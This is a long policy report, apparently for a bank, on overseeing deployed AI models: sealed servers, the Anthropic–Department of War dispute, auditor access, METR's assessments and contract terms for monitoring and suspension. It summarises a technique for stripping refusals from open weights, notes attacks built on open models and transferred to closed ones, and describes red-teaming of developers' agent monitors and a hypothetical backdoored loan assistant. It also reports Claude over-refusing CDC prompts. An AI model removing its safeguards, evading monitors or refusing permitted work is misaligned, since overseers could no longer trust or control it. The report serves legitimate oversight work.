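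Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, announced a single-server version of Gemini in April 2026. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) takes most of its details from Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers. He says the weights exist only in the machine's temporary memory and are erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down and must be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To update the model, the customer either connects the machine briefly over a private line or has the whole server replaced.

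Driggers also says that prompts disappear when a session ends unless the customer chooses to save them. This protects privacy, but if the bank doesn't choose to save them, nobody will have a record of what a thief asked. A bank that buys a sealed machine should therefore set up its own logging before anyone uses it.

### The defence department and Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, now called the Department of War, was partly about limits on use that Anthropic had set but could not check. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

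According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both sides accepted that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

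In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's prohibitions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that AI was too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he added that the prohibitions concerned "high-level usage areas" and gave the company no role in operational decisions.

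That distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because someone has to examine an operation to decide whether it falls into a prohibited area. Anthropic couldn't do this, so it could only trust the department or ask questions. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael took this as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would keep the software running. Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to that use.

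The department was better able to check the model than Anthropic was to check the department. The department and the cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. They gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its behaviour with earlier baselines and human answers.

Michael still called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. His concern about hidden behaviour was reasonable, but the government conceded that this made Claude no riskier than any other black-box model. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer also said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the department's consent, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

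In March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The California court set aside one designation in August. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a supplier could be a risk even if it couldn't switch its model off remotely, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The judges wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

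The majority's point about new versions also applies to the bank. A frozen copy protects it from sudden changes, but it will eventually want a better model, and the next developer may have different terms. Open weights have the same weakness, because a developer that publishes one version can keep the next one closed.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of War on 28 February. It accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule but kept more ways to check how its models are used. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says OpenAI will deploy only through the cloud, run and update its own classifiers, and have cleared staff involved. The company argues that these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes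 automated decisions.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both run in classified cloud systems, so who runs the safety software matters more here than where the machines are. Anthropic handed its model to contractors and kept only a contractual limit. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safeguards and can end the agreement if the department breaks it.

OpenAI doesn't explain what its cleared staff may see, or whom they may tell if they see something wrong. Their clearance would presumably stop them from going to the press. A request to combine phone records with travel records may also look the same to the classifiers whether the people in them are foreign suspects or ordinary Americans, though only combining the Americans' records breaks the agreement.

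The contract also leaves much of the decision to the government, because it rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to the rules won't weaken this, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today. The published text gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the wider phrase "Department policy".

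OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. That may be true of a drone that must fly without a radio link. But a weapon that stays connected could in principle receive targets from a model in the cloud, so the classifiers and staff are still needed.

### Substitutes for live monitoring

A developer that can't monitor the traffic has several other ways to limit misuse. Most work fairly well for a sealed installation but badly for weights that anyone can download.

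| Substitute | Sealed installation | Determined holder of open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting customers | Keeps out unsuitable buyers | Fails once someone passes on a copy |
| Licence terms | The developer can sue or end the service | Bind companies that can be found and sued |
| Built-in refusals | Stay in place if nobody can edit the weights | The holder can remove them |
| Separate classifiers | Can block requests, but go out of date between updates | The holder doesn't run them |
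| Periodic reports | Useful if the machine produces the figures itself | Depend on the holder's honesty |
| Expiring licences | Can stop the machine after a delay | Can't make a copied file stop working |
| Cleared staff on site | May notice misuse that software misses | Need the holder's permission to be there |

Vetting works best with few recipients. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking a model within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with ten recipients (1 − 0.995¹⁰) and over 99% with 1,000.

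Removing a model's refusals takes little work. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in a model's activations that represents refusal by taking the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce activations in that direction. This largely stopped refusals in 13 open chat models and had little effect on their other abilities.

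Refusals can also obstruct honest customers. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The developer of an open model can't make exceptions for trusted users without making them for everybody, although the agency could remove the refusals itself.

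Periodic reports usually contain too little information for a developer to find misuse. For example, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud Hosted Service Specific Terms*, since superseded, required customers to describe their use of each software product in writing, but a customer could comply without mentioning any prompts. A sealed machine could provide more useful information by counting its own classifier's alerts and signing the totals. Claude Gov already recorded risk scores, so a monthly count by category would have given Anthropic some evidence without revealing any operation.

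An expiring licence lets the developer shut off the model, but only after a delay. If a disconnected machine needs a new key every 90 days and the developer learns of misuse at a random moment, the old key will take an average of 45 more days to expire. Google's connected version shuts down after 30 minutes without a signal. Keys that expire sooner give the developer more control, but a military customer will worry that the model could stop during an operation, which is what the department feared from Anthropic.

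Licence terms are the only substitute in the table with some force against a determined holder of open weights, and only if the holder has a business to lose. A bank will probably obey a ban on surveillance, but a criminal group will ignore it.

The developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. This approach is much harder to apply to hacking because programmers need to understand software flaws to fix them.

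### Criminals' use of open models

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not a new kind of attack. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

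This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but weaker evidence that they depend on them, since resold access also worked for them. Still, a developer that discovers resold access can cut it off, but it can't disable a model that someone has downloaded.

Open weights have advantages for the bank. No outside reviewer reads its client files, a court order against the developer won't reach the bank's logs, and nobody can secretly weaken the model it has tested. But the bank becomes responsible for securing the server, and a badly run server could expose more data than a well-run cloud service.

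Independence from the supplier also has limits. The defence department was acting as a customer when it ordered the removal of Claude within 180 days. A contractor with its own copy of a banned model would still have had to remove it.

A bank that downloads a model already on the internet gives criminals nothing they didn't have. The agency's findings therefore give the bank a reason to improve its defences, but little reason to avoid open models. They matter more to a developer deciding whether to publish a stronger model, because it can't undo publication. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all of today's attacks, the models already in circulation may be tolerable. A model that finds flaws faster than companies can fix them would be far more dangerous to publish. A sealed installation would be the better way to offer such a model to a bank that won't send its files to the cloud.

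## Giving an independent auditor the access neither side will give the other

A bank that uses a closed model can't study its weights, and the developer won't show customers the misuse classifiers because attackers could exploit that information. The bank and the developer may both be willing to show more to an independent auditor who agrees to keep it confidential. The auditor can examine the model, the internal documents and the misuse monitoring, then publish a conclusion without disclosing the confidential material.

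Suppose ten banks want to know whether the model behind their loan assistants has hidden behaviour. The banks and the developer agree on the question and on what an independent auditor may see. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, tests the model on the developer's machines, reads internal test results and interviews staff. The developer checks the draft report for trade secrets, and the auditor publishes it without them. All ten banks can use the report, but none can repeat the work, so they have to judge it by who the auditor is, how much the auditor saw, and how much of the evidence was left in after the developer's check.

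### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors deeper access in January 2024, when the publicly known outside audits of leading models had been black-box, with little documentation. Their main argument is that auditors can't rule out failures without some understanding of how the model produces its answers, although one bad answer is enough to prove a failure.

Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor with black-box access can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but may never try the wording that changes them. An auditor with white-box access can train a small classifier to tell the two users apart from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't act on it. Success would tell the auditor less, because a model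 can represent a difference without using it. The bank's auditor could run the same test for an applicant's ethnicity.

White-box access also makes attacks easier to find, because the auditor can calculate, rather than guess, how each small change to the input would push the model towards a bad answer. Researchers developed some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open models and then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones.

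An auditor can also alter the activations directly. If a loan assistant has been tampered with to leave out debts when a file contains a certain phrase, the auditor could search for an internal state in which the model leaves out debts, without having to guess the phrase. Asking the model why it left them out would be less useful, since language models' explanations often don't match their actual reasoning.

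Internal documents and training data help the auditor decide where to look. Researchers who examined widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. If a developer used an unrepresentative group of people to rate the model's answers, an auditor who knows this can test the model for that group's biases.

Casper and colleagues surveyed existing experiments and ran none of their own. Much of their evidence on attacks comes from image models, where the calculation works better than on text. They acknowledge that people who write prompts by hand are still among the most effective attackers of language models. Their survey shows that deeper access gives auditors more methods, but not how many more of the bank's likely problems those methods would find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives good reasons to start with black-box tests,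 since the same test works on any supplier's model and the access carries fewer risks. The bank's own tests are enough for ordinary errors, but deeper access is worthwhile when the fault is rare or somebody may have hidden it.

Casper and colleagues are most convincing when they argue that every audit report should state what access the auditor had and which methods they used. They warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it leads people to trust a system on false grounds. For example, a developer could give an auditor a few days with the API and then advertise that the auditor found nothing serious.

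### Grading access and matching it to safeguards

Later proposals try to make audits easier to describe. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit justifies, using four AI Assurance Levels that range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A bank that reads "independently audited" in a brochure could ask for both grades, because an auditor may have deep access for only a week or shallow access all year.

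The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has worked on the security side. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* introduces an Access–Risk Matrix, a tool for working out which risks come with which access. The framework has four parts:

1. The parties describe the access in shared terms: black-box, grey-box or white-box.
2. They identify the threats. RUSI names theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model, and adversaries turning it into a weapon.
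3. They choose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. The auditor gets only the access and data that the task needs, and only for a limited time.
4. They report incidents and review the risks regularly as threats and rules change.

RUSI also recommends that security concerns not hinder safety-critical tests. The table applies this approach to the bank's auditor. The pairings are illustrative and do not come from RUSI, and the last row adds internal documents.

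| What the auditor gets | What could go wrong | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box: ordinary queries | A thief steals the auditor's key | A key that works only from approved machines and expires after the tests |
| Grey-box: probabilities and some activations | A competitor uses the data to imitate the model | A cap on queries and a log of each one |
| White-box: any analysis, plus fine-tuning | Somebody copies the weights or puts an altered model into service | A separate copy on the developer's machines, which the developer deletes afterwards |
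| Internal documents | Training methods reach a competitor | Named readers, a supervised room and a confidentiality agreement |

For white-box access, Casper and colleagues suggest that the auditor could write tests on a mock version of the model and the developer could run them on the real one. Alternatively, the auditor could work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. An audit inside a secure enclave would also prevent the auditor from taking the weights.

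A rule that no weights may leave the building isn't enough. An auditor who sees that a neuron's activation is 2, and that the product of that activation and a weight is 6, can work out that the weight is 3. With enough of these products, the auditor could reconstruct the model, whereas a small sample of the weights would be fairly harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. The developer shouldn't decide these alone, since it could call any awkward request a security risk.

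### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has since had far more access than the auditors of 2024. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes work with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

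METR then spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

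METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

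A reader needs the evidence to choose between 1.4 and 1.9, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its stated reason was that confidential details might help rival developers move faster.

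METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether a finding depended heavily on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, because readers know where the gaps are. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

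The public still learned something from the arrangement that only an insider could have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

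This assessment has little to do with loan files, but a bank's auditor would face the same trade, in which the developer gives deep access in return for control over what the auditor publishes. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since describing how its researchers save time would help its rivals. But the bank has no way to check whether that reason applies to each deletion.

An auditor can help by saying whether a developer's redactions are justified. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, and judged the redactions justified on balance. For a later report that also relied on non-public evidence, METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out. A bank should prefer auditors who say whether they agree with the developer's decisions about what to remove.

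### An audit of the model

The bank might rely on an auditor to check the model, the developer's handling of data, and the misuse monitoring. A good result on one is poor evidence about the others.

Audits of models are easy to find. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed how well it could do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment helps someone who worries about AI speeding up its own development, but the bank still has to test loan summaries itself.

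### An audit of data handling

Audits of data handling have a longer history. Anthropic and OpenAI offer business customers SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, so it is better evidence than a description of them on a single day.

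The bank has to check closely what the auditor's report covers. A report on access to office systems wouldn't show whether the developer deletes prompts after 30 days, or whether a new service such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps no copy. To test that, the auditor could send invented client files through a test account, wait 31 days, and search the storage systems and backups for them.

### An audit of the misuse monitoring

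The closest published examples of monitoring audits come from METR, which has tested how two developers monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. The method would also work for testing how developers monitor customers' misuse, but these exercises covered only agents working inside the companies, so the bank can't infer from them how well either developer would catch a thief with a stolen key.

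For customer misuse, an auditor would need to measure missed cases, false alarms and staff access, each of which requires different evidence. In the earlier example, a system watching a million accounts caught 87 of the 100 malicious ones and raised about 4,500 false alarms. The other 13 are among the roughly 995,000 accounts with no alarm. An auditor who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 1.3% chance of finding any of the 13. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 205,000 accounts, a fifth of the total.

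Planted cases are therefore the only practical way to measure misses. If the auditor runs 100 simulated campaigns and the system catches 87, its true detection rate for campaigns of that kind is probably between 79% and 92%. Real criminals may do something the auditor didn't think of, so some testers should be free to invent new attacks, as METR's were.

False alarms are easier to measure because they are already in the system's list of alarms. The auditor can read a random sample of 200 alarms, about four of which should be real. But if customers hold the text, the auditor needs their permission, and refusals will skew the sample, so the auditor should report how many refused. With permission from both the bank and the developer, the auditor can read the text behind a false alarm and see why the classifier flagged it, which neither of them can do alone.

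The auditor can check staff access by comparing the log of opened conversations with the flags that were supposed to justify opening them. If 300 randomly chosen entries all have a good reason, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of entries lack one. The log covers only official access, so the auditor should also look for other ways staff could read conversations, such as an engineer's access to backups.

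### The promise to hire auditors by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They had signed a White House accord in September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as having four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. By the end of the year, each must also form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

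Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the AI labs' promises to hire auditors are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that day. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

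Faisal describes the auditor's task as monitoring the safety of the company's models, which corresponds to the first of the bank's three audits. The controls in the roadmap include cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), so an auditor who tests them might also look at how the developer catches hackers. The bank can't assume the auditor will do this, or that anyone will check what happens to its prompts.

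Amazon isn't one of the six, although it stores and reviews the traffic when a bank uses Claude Fable on Bedrock. An auditor Anthropic hires could examine the model thoroughly without seeing the systems that hold that bank's client files.

### Who pays and who chooses

Each of the six companies will hire its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest because an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, and Casper and colleagues look to it for remedies. American auditors of public companies must follow common standards and rules on independence, and a public board oversees them. It took a law, passed after accounting scandals, to impose those rules, so a voluntary promise seems a weak substitute.

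METR avoids part of the problem because it runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. But companies supply the access and the tokens, so they still choose whom to let in. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic announced in October that it would give six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence. People who share an office with the staff they assess may come to share their views, and METR could lose its inside view of the company if Anthropic withdrew the access.

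The record so far is encouraging. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the eleven-week assessment. The criticism evidently didn't lead Anthropic to shut METR out, though other developers may be less tolerant.

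Customers could pay instead, but they would have to share an audit. The eleven-week assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so if 1,000 customers each wanted their own, auditors would need more than 500 years of working time and the developer's staff would sit through 15,000 interviews. Split among those customers, a $1 million audit would cost $1,000 each. But customers who paid nothing could still read the published report, so many would wait for others to pay. A small charge on every customer's API bill would solve this, provided that someone other than the developer chose the auditor. The law also lets a European bank appoint its own auditor for critical services.

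### How soon a finding goes out of date

METR's review of the risk report covered models from 15 July and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, they progressed as much in that time as they used to in seven months. A bank that updates its model every few months may therefore be reading about a version it no longer uses.

The report should name the exact model version, and the developer should tell customers when it replaces that version. New tests can then concentrate on what changed. Findings about procedures may stay valid longer. If reviewers open client files only after a flag, a new model doesn't change that, although a new retention policy would. Placing auditors inside the company permanently would shorten the delay further, but it would also create the closeness that worries Abdullahi.

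### The auditor as a target

Developers are right that every auditor gives thieves another place to attack. In 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR and used it for three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A developer had donated the credits, which would otherwise have cost $600,000. METR found no evidence that the thieves had reached sensitive information, and the key worked only for public models. Still, three weeks is a long time for a stolen key to remain in use at an organisation that holds several developers' secrets.

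METR's safeguards resemble those that RUSI recommends. METR (2026) accepts logins to most of its services only from approved devices, limits which applications can run on its computers, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, because competitors regularly recruit AI researchers, who take what they know with them.

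That comparison works for one auditor at one company. A single break-in at an auditor who works with four leading developers could expose all four, which a break-in through one developer's employee could not. Keeping the weights and the most sensitive documents on each developer's machines limits the damage, but the auditors' notes and draft reports also contain secrets. Using a different auditor for each developer would spread the risk, but it would make it harder for the bank to compare its suppliers, because auditors may test different things and grade them differently.

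## Writing the division of oversight into a contract and testing it

A bank that has decided who should keep its logs, scan them and audit the scanning still has to get the developer to agree. Developers' standard terms cover part of this, but they leave most decisions about suspension to the developer and set no timetable for dealing with an alert. The bank therefore needs a contract that states who holds each right, and it should test the arrangement before sending real client files.

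### What the standard terms already settle

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause that lets Anthropic suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking its rules or that its services are at risk. ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic isn't liable for the business the customer loses as a result. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, also require the customer to answer reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses the service.

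The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has more steps. If one user causes the problem, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that user, and acts itself only if the customer doesn't do so promptly. It may suspend the whole customer if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or to stop a security emergency. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice first, to keep an emergency suspension narrow, and to restore access once it has verified that the customer has fixed the cause. But a customer that OpenAI suspended by mistake has nothing to fix, so the bank should also ask for a term that restores access if the developer can't support its suspicion by a set time.

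On a Friday in April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at a company called Belo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Anthropic's email gave no details of the violation, and Belo could appeal only through a web form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the suspension was apparently a false positive. By then the complaint had spread widely online, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the form or the publicity got the accounts restored.

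The published figures on appeals don't help a bank much. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700, or about 3%. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals for the previous six months, again about 3% of appeals. The low rate may mean that most of the bans were right, or that reviewers rarely change their minds. Neither set of figures includes how long people waited, which a company with 60 idle employees would want to know. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* promises to reverse a decision if an appeal succeeds, but says only that the company "may" give its reasons.

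Compensation is a poor substitute for a contractual deadline because it may not cover the customer's losses. OpenAI's agreement excludes lost profits in most cases and limits most other claims to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A bank that pays $500,000 a year for a model could lose far more than that if its lending stopped for a week.

### Nine rights to assign

The table lists the rights the contract should assign. The arguments come from the arrangements and cases already described, but the last column is an inference about where each right is likely to go wrong.

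| Right | What speaks for each candidate | A combination that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store the content | Deployer: it already protects the same files. Developer: it can compare customers. Cloud provider: it often holds the deployer's other data | The deployer can shorten the storage period without telling anyone |
| Hold the keys | Deployer: it can end access. Developer: evidence survives if the customer is guilty | A suspect can withdraw the key during an investigation |
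| Run detection | Developer: it knows the model and sees attacks on other customers. Cloud provider: it hosts several developers' models. Deployer: it knows its staff's normal work | The deployer runs the only detector and can switch it off |
| Receive alerts | Deployer: it can recognise honest work. Developer: it can act if the deployer doesn't. Auditor: it has no customer to protect | The deployer alone receives alerts about its own management |
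| Read content | Deployer: its staff have clearance. Developer: it can see why its classifier erred. Auditor: it can serve both sides | The people who get the alert may not read the text behind it |
| Suspend service | Developer or cloud provider: it can stop an attack at once. Deployer: it can stop one employee and leave the rest working | A company can cut off the whole deployer on a signal it can't check |
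| Hear appeals | Developer: it understands the detector. Auditor: it didn't make the decision | The person who ordered the suspension decides the appeal |
| Tell third parties | Deployer: it knows its duties of confidentiality. Developer: it may know of other victims | Both may warn the victim, but neither has to |
| Audit the monitoring | Auditor: it can examine both sides' records. Deployer: it bears the cost of false alarms | The company under audit chooses the auditor and edits the report |

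The failure to oversee management is easy to miss because each part of the arrangement looks sensible. Suppose the bank's head of operations uses the model to work out how to hide trading losses. Anthropic's scanner raises a Safety Case, which goes to the bank's security team. The head of operations manages that team and tells them to close the case. Sending a copy of every case to the head of internal audit, who reports to the board, would make it much harder for managers to suppress one. The developer could also receive each case's category and severity, as it does under OpenAI's system, though it might not realise from those that the suspect manages the team handling the case.

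The keys have a similar problem, because a guilty customer could withdraw its key and make the evidence unreadable. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that when Anthropic stores text under a customer's key, it re-encrypts confirmed, severely harmful content outside that key. Anthropic then notifies the customer. That seems a fair compromise, but the bank should know about it before telling clients that it can make everything unreadable. Re-encryption also can't help if the text is only in the customer's own storage.

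The same service gives eligible customers a record of each time one of Anthropic's staff views their text. Each entry lists the time, the message's identifier, the team that viewed it and a code for the reason, but doesn't name the employee. The reason is either a safety review or an incident affecting the customer. Two more codes cover content that Anthropic preserves for an investigation or a child safety report. In a beta version, Anthropic also puts each entry in a signed log that it can add to but not alter, and customers can check the signatures on their own machines.

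To use this record, the bank has to save the identifier that comes with each response. Otherwise it won't know which client's file the employee opened. Entries can take two business days to arrive, so the bank can't rely on them for immediate alerts. The record leaves out automated scanning, and Anthropic doesn't offer the record for Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry. An auditor could sample entries and check whether "safety review" was a good reason in each case, which the bank can't do from the code alone.

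### The table completed for the bank

Suppose the bank uses Claude Fable through Anthropic's own API, with all three parts of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards switched on. It sends 200,000 requests a day in 20,000 sessions. At 20 kilobytes a request, that makes 4 gigabytes of text a day, or 120 gigabytes in a 30-day window.

In the last column, "published" means Anthropic already describes the rule in its terms or documentation. "Suggested" means the rule is an inference, and the bank would have to negotiate it.

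| Right | Who has it | Condition | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store the content | Bank | Its own cloud account | Published |
| | | 30 days, and longer for text behind an open case | Suggested |
| Hold the keys | Bank | It can withdraw them | Published |
| | | Two officers must approve a withdrawal and tell Anthropic the same day | Suggested |
| Run detection | Anthropic | Automated scanning across sessions | Published |
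| Receive alerts | Bank's security team | Full alert | Published |
| | Head of internal audit | A copy of every alert | Suggested |
| | Anthropic | Category and severity, if nobody at the bank opens the alert in time | Suggested |
| Read content | Bank's cleared reviewers | No Anthropic review required | Published |
| | Anthropic | Only text that the bank releases | Suggested |
| Suspend service | Bank | Any user or API key | Suggested |
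| | Anthropic | One key or workspace first; the whole bank only if that won't stop serious harm | Suggested, adapted from OpenAI's terms |
| Hear appeals | An Anthropic reviewer who didn't order the suspension, then the independent auditor | Deadlines as below | Suggested |
| Tell third parties | Bank | Warns a victim within 24 hours | Suggested |
| | Anthropic | Warns the victim if the bank doesn't | Suggested |
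| Audit the monitoring | Independent auditor | Once a year, with planted cases | Suggested |

The bank's software has to send Anthropic a receipt when an analyst opens an alert and another when the analyst closes it. Otherwise, Anthropic won't know when nobody has opened an alert. The receipts need no text from the case. The closing receipt could contain one of a few agreed outcomes, such as misuse, honest work or not enough evidence. Anthropic could then also see which types of alert are usually wrong.

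The bank can also block requests itself. *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026) describes a feature that Anthropic released in August for Claude Enterprise, its product for companies' staff. The feature lets the customer's own software allow or refuse each covered request before the model runs. For instance, the bank could block prompts that contain suspicious activity reports without waiting for Anthropic to detect anything.

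A bank using Bedrock would need to include a date in the table. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards get zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 only until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon's 30-day storage applies to them too, so a bank that wants to keep the text in its own account should arrange this by then.

### How many reviewers the bank needs

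If the scanner raises one case for every 5,000 sessions, the bank gets four cases a day. At 45 minutes each, they take three hours a day to read, or 21 hours a week, which one analyst can do with time left for other work.

If the scanner raises one case for every 500 sessions, the bank gets 40 cases a day, which take 30 hours to read. Over a week that is 210 hours, enough to occupy seven analysts who each read cases for 30 hours. The storage bill stays the same. The alert rate is therefore the most important number to get from the developer before signing.

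If a bank planned for four cases a day but received 40, and its analyst read the oldest first, a case that arrived on the fifth day would wait more than a month. By then the bank would have deleted the text behind it, which is the reason to keep text longer while its case is open.

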